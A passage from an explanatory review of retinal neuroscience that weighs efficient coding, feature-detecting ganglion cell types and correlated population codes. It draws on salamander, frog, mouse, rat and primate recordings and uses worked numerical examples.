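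To find out how, Pitkow and Meister used a computer to pass the naturalistic flicker through each cell's measured receptive field and checked how much correlation was left. For cells 0.3 millimetres apart, the rest of the retina's processing removed 92% of the correlation that receptive field centres alone would produce. The surround accounted for about 25% of that reduction, random variation in the spikes for about 15%, and the cells' nonlinear responses, above all their high firing thresholds, for the remaining 60%. In bright light, the theory requires a surround strong enough to cancel the centre completely, but measured surrounds are weaker, and in macaques they reach only about half the strength of the centre.

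A calculation shows why a threshold weakens correlations so much. Suppose two cells receive signals that follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. Each cell fires only when its signal is at least two standard deviations above average, a typical threshold for these salamander cells. When one signal is that high, the other is usually above average but below threshold, so the correlation in firing is only about 0.22. An ON and an OFF cell might receive signals with a correlation of −0.6. They almost never fire together, but cells that fire so rarely would seldom do so even if their signals were independent, so the correlation in firing is only about −0.02.

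But cells' responses can become less correlated without becoming less redundant. In Pitkow and Meister's model, raising the thresholds of several cells with similar inputs made them less correlated but increased the share of information that they duplicated. Noise also lowers correlations, but by destroying information. Reduced correlations alone therefore do not establish that the code is efficient.

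Pitkow and Meister defended efficient coding on different grounds. If a cell can fire only a few spikes per second on average, a faint, continuous response transmits information poorly, because small spike counts are unreliable. They calculated that a cell averaging 1.1 spikes per second would transmit the most information by staying silent 94.5% of the time and firing at 20 spikes per second for the remaining 5.5%. The median salamander cell transmitted 73% of the maximum information possible at its average rate. Published macaque data gave an estimate of 81%.

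The results of this test were consistent with the theory's objective, but its proposed mechanism played only a minor role. Pitkow and Meister also replaced the limit on signal power assumed in the theory of linear whitening with a limit on the average number of spikes, the limit Barlow had assumed in 1961.

Even the sparse firing of ganglion cells may partly result from recording in isolated tissue. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that these cells generally fire at a high baseline rate in awake mice, which is hard to reconcile with long silences and rare bursts.

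### Natural gaze shifts

Naturalistic flicker is still very different from what an eye normally sees. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, played natural films to salamander retinas and recorded 152 ganglion cells. The cells' responses were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. Eye movements were another gap between experiments and natural vision. A primate's gaze jumps several times a second, and each jump replaces the image across the whole retina at once.

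In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) added eye movements by shifting photographs along the paths that marmosets' eyes had followed while viewing natural scenes, including large jumps and the small drifts between them. They showed each photograph for one second to isolated marmoset retinas and recorded ON and OFF parasol cells and ON and OFF midget cells. The main analysis used three retinas and 176 to 494 pairs of cells of each type.

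The responses of OFF midget cells were much less correlated than the image, as the theory predicts. ON parasol cells hardly reduced the correlations, and OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between. ON and OFF parasol cells also tended to fire together, which is odd because they respond to opposite changes in light.

Karamanlis and colleagues then measured redundancy itself by comparing the information in two cells' joint response with the sum of what each cell carried alone. The measure is 0 when the cells' information is independent and 1 when one of the cells adds nothing. If each cell carries 1 bit and the pair together carries 1.8 bits, it is 0.2. Redundancy exceeded 0.2 for neighbouring ON parasol cells but was often close to zero for OFF midget pairs. All four cell types had low redundancy under uncorrelated flicker, the standard laboratory stimulus, so experiments using only that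 stimulus would have missed the effect.

The same pattern appeared in mice when the four types of alpha ganglion cell responded to photographs that moved according to the horizontal gaze shifts of freely moving mice. The sustained OFF alpha cells strongly reduced the correlations. The other three types kept sizeable correlations, and the transient ON and OFF alpha cells often fired together.

The explanation is that many ganglion cells, like the Y cells in cats, combine their inputs nonlinearly. The receptive field of such a cell contains smaller subunits, probably bipolar cells, and each passes on increases in its signal but mostly blocks decreases. If a fine texture has contrasts of (1, −1, 1, −1) at four subunits, a linear cell adds these to zero. An ON cell that blocks negative values gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An OFF cell, for which darkening counts as positive, gets 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.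 When the gaze lands on a textured region, all the nonlinear cells there can therefore fire at once, whether they are ON or OFF.

Several results support this account. Parasol cells' responses were more correlated when the gaze landed on regions with a lot of fine contrast than on smoother regions of similar brightness. Linear-nonlinear models did not reproduce this difference. Karamanlis and colleagues then built a model with subunits, fitted it to responses to striped patterns and used it to predict responses to the moving photographs. Most of the correlation between parasol cells came from the fixations where this model's predictions differed most from those of a linear model. Cell types with more strongly nonlinear receptive fields removed less of the image's correlation.

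This may be compatible with the 2012 experiment, in which nonlinearity removed correlations, because the nonlinearities act at different stages. A high threshold applied after a cell sums its inputs makes firing rare, which reduces correlations between cells that receive similar signals. A threshold on each subunit makes a cell sensitive to texture, which can add correlations because neighbouring cells often receive similar texture. The naturalistic flicker used in 2012 had no edges or textures, so the second effect was much less likely to appear. The experiments also differed in species and cell types, so the stimulus may not be the whole explanation.

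### Replies from the efficient coding side

The most obvious defence of efficient coding is that retinal signals are noisy. The theory calls for complete decorrelation only when signals are clean. When they are noisy, some redundancy helps because the brain can average several cells. Karamanlis and colleagues answered that their images were bright and high in contrast, and that the cells responded very consistently when the same film was repeated. ON parasol cells were the most correlated of the four types and also the most reliable. If their redundancy existed to compensate for their own noise, one would expect the most correlated cells to be the least reliable.

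The code could still be efficient for the whole population, even though it looks wasteful in pairs of parasol cells. Parasol and midget cells share some noise, so correlations among parasol cells might help the brain clean up signals from midget cells. Karamanlis and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt it, because the two cell types send signals along separate pathways and at different speeds.

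Others have widened the theory. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, writes its general form roughly as follows:

best cell properties = those that maximise the average of (objective − *λ* × cost)

The objective might be the total information about the image, the cost might be energy, and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. The average is over the images and noise the animal encounters. Maximising total information is only one possible objective. A cell might instead transmit whatever best predicts the next moment, respond to surprises, or quickly detect changes in the surroundings. Different cell types could have different objectives, and the formula fits a cell that detects prey just as well as one that transmits pixels.

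Efficient coding has had successes in this broader form. Młynarski cites a 2012 study by Eizaburo Doi and colleagues, who found that receptive fields in the primate retina are consistent with maximising information when each cell can draw only on nearby photoreceptors. Models that optimise a whole population of cells for natural films develop several cell types, and larger populations develop more. This partly answers an old complaint that efficient coding could not explain why the retina has so many cell types.

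*Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, a 2023 study that Młynarski co-wrote, reports a more demanding test. The theory of Srinivasan and colleagues implies that surrounds should be broad and weak where noise dominates and sharp where the signal is clean. The researchers recorded thousands of mouse ganglion cells across much of the retina. Cells viewing the dim lower part of the visual field had broad, shallow surrounds, while cells viewing the bright upper part had sharp ones, with a rapid change around the horizon. The theory predates the recordings by four decades, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit them.

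### When the objective can change

The general formula cannot be proved wrong, because for any set of ganglion cells, however wasteful they look, someone can write down an objective that they maximise. Barlow acknowledged this flexibility, writing that if someone clearly showed that the nervous system was inefficient in some way, that could "quite easily be incorporated into the hypothesis". He called the proposals "orientating ideas" and wanted researchers to judge them by whether they made sense of known facts and led to fruitful experiments, and efficient coding has done very well by that standard.

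But a guide to research is different from a claim about what the retina is for, and recordings can contradict only versions of the theory that fix the objective, the cost, the noise and the images before anyone looks at the spikes. Several such versions have failed. The salamander recordings contradict the version in which the linear receptive field does most of the decorrelating in bright light. Another version, in which every major cell type removes the correlations of natural scenes as far as noise allows, fails for marmoset parasol cells unless their redundancy helps some other type. According to the Bernstein Network's *Jointly active when it matters* (2025), a press release on the marmoset and mouse study, some classes of cell follow the efficient coding hypothesis well and other prominent classes do not.

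Conclusions about the parasol cells depend on what replaces the failed version of this view. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the cells' joint firing marks local contrast and lets the brain distinguish it from a change in brightness, which might also alter a single cell's firing. This is plausible, but the recordings can't give further support to an objective chosen because it fits them. The objective would gain support if it predicted something new, such as which brain cells respond to joint parasol firing, or which errors an animal makes when an experimenter disrupts the joint firing without changing each cell's average rate.

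The idea that parasol cells help to clean up midget signals is easier to test with recordings. One could fit a model to simultaneous recordings of both cell types, remove the parasol correlations while keeping the number of spikes the same, and measure how much information about natural scenes remains. If the altered population carried more information, the correlations would be wasteful by the theory's original standard. A defender could reply that total information was never the objective. Recording more spikes from the same cells would not settle that disagreement, which would be about what the brain needs from them.

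## The view that each cell type detects a feature

The main alternative to efficient coding is the view that the retina discards most of the image and sends the brain signals about particular events instead of a compressed picture.

The idea began with Horace Barlow's experiments on frogs. He found that the frog's ON-OFF cells respond strongly to movement, and that a light at the far edge of the receptive field weakens their response to a light at its centre. The field is about as large as a fly looks from striking distance, and Barlow (1953) found it hard to avoid the conclusion that these cells act as "fly detectors". Barlow (1969) recalled having been less interested in flies at the time than in how responses depend on the amount of light and the area it covers.

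### The frog's four kinds of signal

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, argued that testing cells with small spots of light could lead to correct but misleading laws. A spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and a cell might respond to any of them. They wanted to show frogs things they eat or flee from, along with geometric shapes, then work out what the effective stimuli had in common.

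They placed a live frog in front of a grey aluminium dome about 36 centimetres across and used magnets to slide objects over its inner surface. Meanwhile, an electrode recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain. Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups:

| Group | Width of receptive field | What makes it fire |
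|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | About 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than its background, moving or still |
| Convexity detectors | Somewhat larger, for example 7° | A small dark object with a curved or pointed boundary |
| Moving-edge detectors | About 12° | Any edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detectors | About 15° | A drop in light, most of all at the centre of the field |

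The convexity detectors, which became famous, did not respond to changes in the general light level. They did not fire when a dark square wider than the receptive field entered edge first, but they fired well when it entered corner first. They responded best to an object about half as wide as the field and kept firing if it stopped inside. A tenth of a second of darkness ended that firing permanently. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they cast a shadow.

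Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's eye view, in front of a frog, and a convexity detector did not respond. The cell fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but it stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

The frog's behaviour made "bug" an attractive name for what one group of cells detects. A frog will starve among motionless food, yet it leaps at any object of insect size that moves like an insect. But Lettvin and colleagues did not test whether a frog needs these cells to catch prey. They had stronger evidence for dividing the cells into four groups, although some cells fell between the first two. Each group's fibres ended at their own depth in the tectum, forming four aligned maps of the retina.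 When the researchers cut the optic nerve and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to the correct depths. This evidence has no bearing on whether "bug" is the right word for what one of the groups responds to.

### Too many cell types for a simple filter

Most vision scientists treated the frog as a special case and assumed that in mammals the complex processing happens in the brain. Gollisch and Meister found this hard to reconcile with the anatomy. In the textbook account, the retina adjusts to the light level and sharpens the image. The horseshoe crab does both within its layer of photoreceptors. Gollisch and Meister doubted that vertebrates would need at least 50 types of retinal neuron, with such intricate wiring, to do only the same.

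Estimates of the number of ganglion cell types have kept rising. Gollisch and Meister put the number at about 15 in mammals in 2010. Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke gave the usual range as 20 to 30 in *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina* (2018). In 2022, Jillian Goetz and colleagues identified 42 types in the mouse by combining light responses, cell shape and gene activity. Primates have at least 20. According to Kling and colleagues, each primate type other than the midget, parasol and small bistratified cells makes up only about 1 to 4% of the ganglion cells in the peripheral retina.

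What each cell type computes is better evidence for this view than the large number of types, because models of efficient coding also produce several cell types when they optimise a whole population for natural films. Roska and Meister made the two ideas precise enough to compare. A "pixel sensor" takes a weighted average of the light over its receptive field and recent past, and raises or lowers its firing rate accordingly. A "feature detector" is selective, so it stays silent for most images, and invariant, so it responds to its feature despite changes in other aspects of the image. The face detector in a camera has both properties, since it ignores most of the scene but responds to many different faces in different light.

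Some cells come close to being pixel sensors. A midget cell in the primate fovea gets most of its excitation from one bipolar cell, which gets its input from one cone, and this leaves little room for elaborate computation. The cat's X cells add up light almost linearly. In the mouse, however, the smallest ganglion cell, called W3, does not carry the detailed picture. It stays silent during films of what a mouse sees as it moves around, and fires when a small target moves against a still background.

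Feature detection would also make the brain's work easier. Gollisch and Meister point out that a brain cell could compute the direction of a moving spot from a weighted sum of the firing of direction-selective ganglion cells. To get the same answer from pixels, the brain would have to do the nonlinear computation itself.

However, the retina can perform a sophisticated computation, such as extrapolating motion, without a cell type specialised for it. Photoreceptors respond several tens of milliseconds late, and in that time a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Yet when a bar moves across the retina, the peak of ganglion cell activity keeps up with the bar or runs along its leading edge. Gollisch and Meister trace this to two common properties of retinal circuits. Receptive fields are wide, so cells ahead of the bar begin firing early. A cell's sensitivity also drops soon after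 it starts to respond, which cuts off the activity behind the bar.

### An object that moves differently from its background

The frog experiment with the photograph raises a problem for every moving eye, because the eye's own movements shift the image. Even when a person stares at one point, the image drifts over about half a degree, or roughly 60 cones, so a cell that responded to all motion would fire constantly. To pick out a moving object, the visual system has to compare motion in one place with motion around it.

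Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2003), in *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina*, tested whether the retina makes this comparison. They showed striped patterns to isolated salamander and rabbit retinas. One patch, representing an object, covered the centre of a cell's receptive field, and other stripes filled the background. Both jittered at random, much as an image does during steady gaze. The patch moved identically in two conditions, while the background either jittered with it, as if only the eye had moved, or followed a different path.

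Some cell types, including the salamander's fast OFF cells and the rabbit's ON brisk transient cells, fired vigorously when the object and background followed different paths and almost stopped when the paths matched. The rabbit's OFF brisk transient cells showed much less difference, so the effect depends on cell type. Replacing the background with plain grey or swapping the black and white stripes had little effect on the sensitive cells' responses to the object.

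Background motion alone cannot explain the silence, because both conditions had the same amount. When the object and background followed the same path but one was delayed, the suppression persisted only if the delay was no more than about a tenth of a second. Strychnine, which blocks one kind of inhibition, also largely removed the suppression.

Baccus, Ölveczky and colleagues (2008), in *A Retinal Circuit That Computes Object Motion*, then recorded from the salamander's interneurons to find the parts of the circuit. It works in four steps:

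1. Bipolar cells under the object respond to each jerk of the stripes. Their voltage follows the light almost linearly, and it reverses when the stripes swap colours.
2. Their synapses pass on increases in voltage and mostly block decreases. The ganglion cell adds up the output of at least 20 bipolar cells, some of which become active whichever way the stripes move. It therefore receives a brief pulse of excitation at each jerk, whatever the pattern.
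3. In the background, similar pulses drive amacrine cells with fibres several millimetres long. These carry inhibition to the bipolar endings under the object.
4. If object and background jerk together, the inhibition arrives with the excitation and blocks it. If they jerk at different times, the excitation gets through.

When the researchers injected current into one of these amacrine cells, the excitation reaching the object-sensitive ganglion cells weakened, which is direct evidence for the third step. In the model that fitted best, inhibition divides the bipolar signal:

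output of one bipolar ending = *N*(*b* / (1 + 1.04*a*))

Here *b* is the bipolar cell's signal, *a* is the amacrine cell's activity on a scale from 0 to 1, and *N* is the synapse's nonlinear response. At its strongest, the inhibition cuts the signal only to 49%. In an invented example where each jerk of the object gives *b* = 2 and the synapse passes on only the part of the signal above 1, that is enough to silence a cell.

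| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object signal, *b* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inhibition if the background moves with the object, *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibition if the background moves at other times, *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The background jerks three times in both cases. When the jerks coincide, the signal drops from 2 to 0.98, just below the threshold.

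This circuit detects a difference in timing between the object's motion and the background's, and never compares their directions. The cell should therefore fall silent if the two move in exactly opposite directions at the same moments, even though the object is plainly moving against its background. Ölveczky and colleagues tested this and found that the cells were suppressed. They noted that such perfect opposition rarely occurs in nature. "Object motion" is therefore a good name for what usually makes these cells fire.

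Mice carry out a similar computation with a somewhat different circuit. *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion* reports that an amacrine cell that excites the W3 ganglion cell is already sensitive to object motion, so some of the selectivity arises before W3. *Inhibitory Control of Feature Selectivity in an Object Motion Sensitive Circuit* examines what keeps W3 silent when the whole image moves, and reports that another amacrine type, TH2, responds quickly to such motion.

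### A dark shape that approaches

The mouse's PV5 cell fires when a dark spot expands but hardly at all when one moves sideways. Thomas Münch and colleagues found the cell in mice with fluorescent labels in certain ganglion cells. They showed that it also fires strongly when the rest of the scene brightens as the spot expands.

That response to expansion in a brightening scene rules out a simple alternative, a cell that just measures how much the total light has dropped. Imagine that a spot's edges darken or brighten small regions by 1 unit each, and that inhibition ignores the first 0.1 units of brightening in any region:

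| Stimulus | Darkening | Brightening | Cell that adds all light | Cell with thresholded inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot expands | 2 regions by 1 | None | 2 | 2 |
| Spot slides sideways | 1 region by 1 | 1 region by 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Spot expands while the scene brightens | 2 regions by 1 | 40 regions by 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

Both cells distinguish expansion from sliding motion in steady light. When the background gets brighter, only the cell with the threshold still does so, because the small increase in each region is too weak to cause inhibition.

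The inhibition also has to arrive in time. Its route passes through one more interneuron than the excitatory route, which should delay it. Gollisch and Meister suggest that it still arrives in time because ON bipolar cells connect to the AII amacrine cells through electrical junctions, which are faster than chemical synapses.

Researchers have not found a matching cell for bright objects. That difference would make sense if the circuit evolved to detect predators against the sky, but also if it evolved to detect dark, growing shapes for any of several other reasons.

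### Names depend on the stimuli

In 1964 Barlow, Hill and Levick objected to the names of these cells. They wrote that they agreed closely with Lettvin's ideas but "do not feel happy with the names they give their units", a remark that Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) reprints.

Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality in a stimulus that excited it most. Because nobody can try every stimulus, such a name describes the most effective stimulus found so far. They acknowledged that studying the effect of curvature alone would require testing every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways.

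The mouse's JAM-B cell, named for a molecule it makes, shows how a later experiment can add to the description of what a cell detects. In 2008 In-Jung Kim and colleagues reported that the cell responds to upward motion. Six years later, Roska and Meister's catalogue still listed it as a direction-selective OFF cell, with no mention of colour. Then in 2016 Maximilian Joesch and Markus Meister reported that turning ultraviolet light off or green light on excites the cell. Experiments with grey stimuli could not have revealed this colour response. The green signal comes from the rods, which nobody had expected to oppose the cones in this way. Joesch and Meister suggested that mice might use the colour signal in social communication.

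A single cell type can also signal two things at once. Stéphane Deny and colleagues (2017) recorded many fast OFF cells in the rat retina while a bar moved about. Cells near the bar changed their firing almost in proportion to its position. Cells of the same type farther away responded little to its position but did respond to changes in its speed. Recording only the cells near the bar would have made the type look like a simple position sensor. Macaque parasol cells, which efficient coding researchers have studied mainly for contrast and redundancy, also prefer approaching motion.

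A second description of a cell may in some cases be compatible with the first. JAM-B might detect a dark ultraviolet object moving upwards, and the parasol cell might respond to approach because approaching objects change the contrast in its field. But each added condition weakens the claim that the cell is a detector, because the brain can no longer determine from the cell's firing alone which of several events occurred.

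Even a strongly selective cell can be a poor detector if its feature is rare. Suppose a cell fires in 90% of moments when a bug is present and in only 1% of other moments, and that bugs are present 0.1% of the time. The chance that a bug is there when the cell fires is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

More than nine in ten of the cell's responses would be to something other than its supposed target. A frog might still do well to snap every time, since a wasted snap does it little harm. Assessing a label therefore requires knowing how often the cell fires during ordinary vision. The W3 cell's silence during films of a mouse's own movement is much better evidence for its label than a strong response to a chosen target would be.

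### Features that change with the light

The experiments above mostly used one light level, but some cells respond to different features when the light level changes. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues describe one example, the large ON alpha cells of the mouse. When each rod absorbs about half a photon per second, these cells add up light linearly and, like the cat's X cells, do not respond when the light and dark halves of the receptive field swap. At around 100 photons per rod per second, the same cells respond to every swap, as Y cells do.

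The ganglion cell becomes sensitive to fine texture in brighter light because of a change at the synapses of the ON bipolar cells. In dim light, these synapses transmit increases and decreases in light about equally well. Brighter light makes the bipolar cells' voltage more negative, which moves the synapses into a range where they transmit mainly increases.

The surround of an ON alpha ganglion cell also changes with light level. In very dim light, a spot 1 millimetre wide excites the cell as effectively as a smaller spot does. Above about 10 photons per rod per second, the large spot suddenly becomes much less effective, seemingly because a wide-reaching amacrine cell now receives enough input to fire spikes and inhibit the ganglion cell.

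Other cells even change the sign of their response. Two studies of mouse retinas found cells that responded only to brightening, or only to darkening, at one light level and to both at another. The studies disagreed on how many cells did this and at which light levels. Recordings in the thalamus of anaesthetized mice showed similar changes, so at least some of these changes reach the brain. In salamanders, a large shift of the image in the periphery can make ganglion cells switch from signalling darkening (OFF) to signalling brightening (ON) for a few tenths of a second. Gollisch and Meister could not say what this switch is for.

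Some of the most dramatic results may be partly artefacts. Direction-selective cells can reverse their preferred direction after 40 seconds of moving stripes, but the experimenters had detached the retina from the pigmented layer that rods need to recover from bright light. The changes in ON alpha cells are harder to dismiss, because researchers know much of the mechanism, which operates at ordinary light levels.

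None of these changes requires new connections. A supporter of feature detection can still say that each cell detects a feature under given conditions, and the brain can get information about conditions such as the light level from other cells. Whether the brain corrects for the changes is an open question, and giving each cell type a fixed label obscures the possibility that the brain might need to.

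### Distinct signals without known features in primates

The best examples of cell types that detect features come from frogs, salamanders, rabbits and mice. The view is harder to support in primates, because their most numerous ganglion cells behave much like pixel sensors and their rarer ones are difficult to study.

Kling and colleagues showed macaque retinas 10,000 grey photographs, each for a tenth of a second, and compared how 12 cell types responded. For every response, they measured how long the firing took to peak and to die down. Most types had a characteristic range of these times. Among the rarer types, even the slowest responses of an ON smooth monostratified cell peaked earlier than the fastest responses of a broad thorny cell. The timing of the smooth cells' responses also varied little from image to image, so these cells might be useful for marking when something happened.

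These differences are to be expected if each type has its own job, but they do not show what the jobs are. Roska and Meister's catalogue lists the broad thorny cell as the likely primate counterpart of the mouse's W3 cell. Nothing moves in flashed grey photographs, so they cannot be used to test whether broad thorny cells detect moving objects. Kling and colleagues suggest testing colour, object motion and the flow of the whole image next, and leave open which visual features drive the different types.

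### What an animal loses

To learn what a signal is for, researchers can trace where it goes in the brain, or silence the cells that send it and watch what the animal does. Tracing is easier and sometimes informative. The direction-selective ON cells send their fibres only to the accessory optic system, a set of small brain areas that help keep the eyes steady as the animal moves. These cells respond well when the whole image slips across the retina, so their targets and responses suggest the same role. The JAM-B cell, however, sends fibres to both the thalamus and the superior colliculus (the mammalian counterpart of the frog's tectum), which serve many kinds of vision, and Roska and Meister considered its downstream role unclear.

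One of the earliest behavioural tests examined the frog's dimming detectors, which fire together in a fast rhythm when a large dark shape expands. Lettvin and colleagues had already seen these cells fire in synchrony after sudden darkening, but had named them for their response to dimming. Later experimenters abolished the rhythm with a drug that blocks a type of inhibitory receptor. Gollisch and Meister report that the treated frogs no longer escaped from an approaching dark object. This links the rhythm to escape more closely than any recording could, although such a drug affects many synapses besides those that produce the rhythm.

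In 2021 Fei Wang and colleagues used genetic methods to destroy or suppress one cell type, PV5, in mice. The mice largely stopped fleeing or freezing when a dark disc expanded above them. Activating the cells made mice run for cover even without a disc. These results are strong evidence that PV5 cells can act as an alarm, and they establish much more than the cells' firing and wiring had. The experiment tested defensive behaviour, so it does not exclude other uses, such as recognising recurring images.

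Experiments of this kind cover only a handful of the mouse's 40 or so types, including the melanopsin cells that help set the body clock. In monkeys, the best-known silencing experiment blocked all the ON cells at once, so it could not separate the roles of individual types.

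## Whether cells firing together carry a message of their own

Silencing experiments treat each cell type as a separate channel to the brain, and efficient coding and feature detection mostly do the same. The third view is that part of the retina's message lies in which cells fire together. Researchers built arrays that record whole populations of cells, and a major reason was to look for this part of the message.

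### Shared signals and shared noise

Two ganglion cells may fire together because the image drives them both, which is called signal correlation. For example, neighbouring OFF cells both fire when a shadow crosses their overlapping receptive fields. A ganglion cell's response also varies when the same image is repeated. The part of this variation that nearby cells share is called noise correlation, and it arises because a noisy photoreceptor or interneuron feeds both cells or because electrical junctions link them.

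To separate the correlation caused by a film from noise correlation, experimenters play the film many times and compare cell A's spikes on one run with cell B's spikes on another. Any correlation that remains must come from the film, because the random variation on separate runs is unrelated. They then subtract it from the correlation between the two cells on the same run to get the noise correlation.

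Signal correlation follows from the cells' separate input-output rules, so an experimenter could work it out from single-cell recordings. The dispute is therefore about noise correlation, which in principle could carry the whole message. In this invented example, the table gives the probability of each response to two stimuli:

| | Both silent | Only A fires | Only B fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
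| Stimulus 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stimulus 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose cells A and B each fire half the time, whichever of two equally likely stimuli appears. Each cell's response alone carries 0 bits about the stimulus. But the cells always agree for stimulus 1 and always disagree for stimulus 2, so their responses together carry 1 bit, which is enough to identify the stimulus. Someone who recorded the cells separately would conclude that neither carried information about the stimulus.

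The example works because the noise correlation changes from +1 to −1 with the stimulus. In real retinas, noise correlation usually changes little between stimuli. It can still affect how the brain should interpret the spikes, but it is much less likely to act as a hidden signal of this kind.

### Synchronous spikes as symbols

Markus Meister, Leon Lagnado and Denis Baylor argued for a joint code in 1995, using recordings from salamanders. Meister reviewed the evidence in *Multineuronal codes in retinal signaling*. In complete darkness, neighbouring ganglion cells fired within 20 milliseconds of each other about 20 times as often as chance would predict. For two cells that each fire once a second, that means about 48 coincidences a minute instead of 2.4. The excess disappeared between cells about 0.4 millimetres apart. Flashes, moving stripes and random flicker changed how often particular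 groups of cells fired together, but the groups stayed the same.

Joint spikes from two cells also had their own receptive field, which was smaller than either cell's and lay where the two cells' fields overlapped. Meister's working explanation was that one amacrine cell with a small receptive field drives both ganglion cells, so a joint spike marks activity in that amacrine cell. Meister and colleagues proposed that synchronous events, rather than single spikes, are the basic symbols of the retinal code. Ten cells can form 45 pairs and 120 triplets, so such a code could send many more messages than the optic nerve has fibres.

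Meister tested the idea on a toy model of a retina in which two ganglion cells respond to three neighbouring regions, each bright or dark with equal probability. Each region has an interneuron that fires with a small probability *p* when the region is bright. The left ganglion cell receives input from the left and middle regions, and the right one from the middle and right regions. In one version, a single middle interneuron drives both ganglion cells. In the other, each ganglion cell has its own middle interneuron, and these interneurons fire independently.

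With the shared interneuron, a joint spike nearly always means that the middle region is bright, and a lone spike points to one of the outer regions. Each of these three events identifies one bright region, which conveys 1 bit, and occurs with an average probability of *p*/2, so the total is 1.5*p* bits. Without the shared interneuron, joint spikes are very rare, and either of two regions could have caused a lone spike, which therefore conveys only half a bit. Each of the two cells fires with an average probability of *p*, so the total is 1.0*p* bits. The joint code therefore conveys 50% more information, even though each cell on its own behaves the same in both versions.

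Schnitzer and Meister (2003), in *Multineuronal firing patterns in the signal from eye to brain*, developed an efficient way to find groups of cells that fire together in salamander recordings. Some groups had seven or more cells, and together the groups may have accounted for over half of all recorded spikes. That share measures how common joint firing is, not whether it carries a message of its own. Cells that share a noisy input would also often fire together, as they did in the dark, when there was no image to encode.

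### What a decoder loses by ignoring correlations

In 2001 Sheila Nirenberg and colleagues measured how much information about the image would be lost by treating the cells as independent. Their measure starts with a response *r* from a pair of cells. A decoder with a correct model of the pair assigns the stimulus *s* the probability *p*(*s*|*r*). A decoder that assumes independence multiplies the two cells' separate probabilities and arrives at a different answer, *p*ᵢₙ(*s*|*r*). Then

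information lost = average of log₂ [*p*(*s*|*r*) / *p*ᵢₙ(*s*|*r*)]

In the two-cell example, the correct model assigns a probability of 1 to the true stimulus, while the independent model assigns 1/2. The loss is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, which is all of the information. For pairs of mouse ganglion cells responding to natural films, the loss was less than 10% of the information. Nirenberg and colleagues concluded that ganglion cells act largely as independent encoders.

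This is compatible with frequent synchronous firing. Suppose two cells respond identically to a change in the image and have equal amounts of noise, much of it shared. The best way to detect the change is to add up their spikes, and would be even if their noise were independent. Shared noise makes the sum less reliable, but a decoder that treats the noise as independent detects the change as well as one that accounts for the sharing.

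Pairs are a poor guide to populations, however. Depending on how the correlations are arranged, a small benefit per pair could grow with the number of cells or shrink to almost nothing. Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008), in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, therefore used a recording of every parasol cell in a small patch of macaque retina, 11 ON and 16 OFF cells. They extended the linear-nonlinear model so that each cell's firing rate also depends on recent spikes:

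rate of cell *i* = exp(*k*ᵢ·*s* + effect of its own recent spikes + sum of the effects of other cells' recent spikes + constant)

A spike from a neighbouring ON cell briefly tripled one ON cell's predicted firing rate, while spikes from nearby OFF cells lowered it. These couplings may not be physical connections, since shared noisy input would also produce them.

Pillow and colleagues also fitted a version of their model without couplings between cells. Both versions predicted a cell's average response to a new film almost equally well, capturing 80 to 95% of its variation for 26 of the 27 cells. But on individual runs, the couplings improved the prediction of a cell's spikes by about 8%. Much of what looks like noise in a single cell is shared with its neighbours and can be predicted from their spikes.

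To measure how much this matters for vision, they used each version of the model to reconstruct the flicker from the spikes. The coupled model recovered 20% more information. When they decoded isolated pairs of cells from the same recording, the gain was 10% or less, in line with earlier work on pairs. Recording the complete mosaic thus settled one part of the disagreement by showing that the benefit for a population of parasol cells, though still modest, is larger than results from pairs suggest.

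### Moonlight

All these decoding studies used bright light. In *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020) recorded the same rat ganglion cells in daylight conditions and in light about as dim as moonlight, when each rod absorbs about one photon per second. Noise correlations were stronger and extended farther in dim light. The researchers fitted models with and without couplings, as Pillow and colleagues had done, and decoded the brightness of one square of a flickering checkerboard from a small group of neighbouring cells. They did this for two OFF types, brisk transient and brisk sustained.

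| Cell type and light | Extra information with couplings | How often one cell beat the group decoded as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk transient, daylight | 22% | 50% |
| Brisk transient, moonlight | 105% | 83% |
| Brisk sustained, daylight | 3% | 19% |
| Brisk sustained, moonlight | 4% | 28% |

The last column shows that in moonlight, decoding a whole group of brisk transient cells as if they were independent usually gave less information than decoding the central cell alone. In the groups where this happened, the single cell gave 75% more information on average. If one OFF cell fires a burst, the light has probably dimmed a little. If all its neighbours fire too, a decoder that treats each burst as independent evidence infers a large drop in light, even though the cells may only have shared the same noise.

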